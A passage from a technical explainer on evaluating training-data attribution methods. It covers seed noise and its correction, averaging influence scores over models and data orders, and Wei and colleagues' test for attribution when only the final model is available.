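where $\lambda$ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the data. If $\lambda$ were 100, even perfect predictions would score only 0.10 with one retrained model, but 0.91 with 500.

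Vary and colleagues measured $\lambda$ on three models for tests that remove large random subsets instead of single examples. The last two columns show the highest score the formula allows.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | One model per subset | Five models per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

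A score of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from a nearly perfect method or a mediocre one, depending on the number of retrained models. Vary and colleagues correct for seed noise by estimating it from differences between models trained on the same subset, which requires only two models per subset. Their correction reproduced the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer retraining runs. They also correct a bias that comes from ranking only a few items. Seed noise is not a problem in the tests by Deng and colleagues because both runs share the same randomness. With 50 removed examples, the ranking bias in those tests would lower a correlation of 0.85 by only about 0.01.

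Testing single examples across many seeds takes a lot of compute even for small models. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-2 with 1,024 training sequences, 50 removed examples and 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Within each seed, the runs with and without an example shared initial parameters and data order, which removes some of the noise while still measuring an average effect.

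Averages may be the better guide for choosing data for future models, because their random seeds aren't known yet. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with AdamW and removed the 5,000 images that influence functions identified as most harmful. Accuracy improved more when they averaged the scores over ten models than when they used each model's own scores to prune its data. This result is stronger evidence about influence functions than about the two standards, because influence functions don't follow any particular run's path. A method that does might benefit less from averaging.

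Averaging over data orders also hides most of the effect of an example's position, as it does in SOURCE. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, for plain SGD with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the effect of a small change in an example's weight eventually approaches the value given by the influence-function formula, except in directions where the loss is flat. In those directions, the effect can still depend on the path of training. The proof assumes that training settles at a local minimum, which may not happen in a single pass over the data.

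### When only the final model exists

Neither standard can be applied to most published models, because outsiders have no record of the run and can't repeat it. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a test for people who have the training data and the finished model but nothing else. They continue training the model twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and compare the results. The score is

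$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta^{-z}, z_{\text{test}}) - \ell(\theta^{+}, z_{\text{test}})\big] ,$$

where $\theta^{-z}$ is the model after further training without $z$ and $\theta^{+}$ the model after further training on everything. Subtracting the second loss matters because few models have fully converged, so further training would change them anyway. The average is over random data orders.

Wei and colleagues compared this score with several gradient-based methods on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one dataset of film reviews. They left out 50 or 100 examples from each and used 100 data orders. The dot product of the training and test gradients, which is TracIn with only the final checkpoint, was among the most accurate methods at first but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions lost less accuracy over longer training but never reached the dot product's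 best results. Agreement was much lower on images and on film reviews, where the model was a version of BERT trained with AdamW. Averaging over more data orders improved agreement, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20.

Published models trained with Adam usually come without $m$ and $v$, so further training restarts both averages from zero, and the first updates depend mostly on the signs of the new gradients. The test therefore measures how the model responds to an example under a new optimizer state, rather than the one from the original run.

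Wei and colleagues therefore describe the result as the model's sensitivity to an example, which can differ from the example's contribution to the model. If the model has already learned an example thoroughly, the example's gradient is close to zero, and leaving it out of a short period of further training may change almost nothing, even if it mattered a great deal earlier. The procedure also works for data the model has never seen, so a high score is not evidence that an example was in the original training set.
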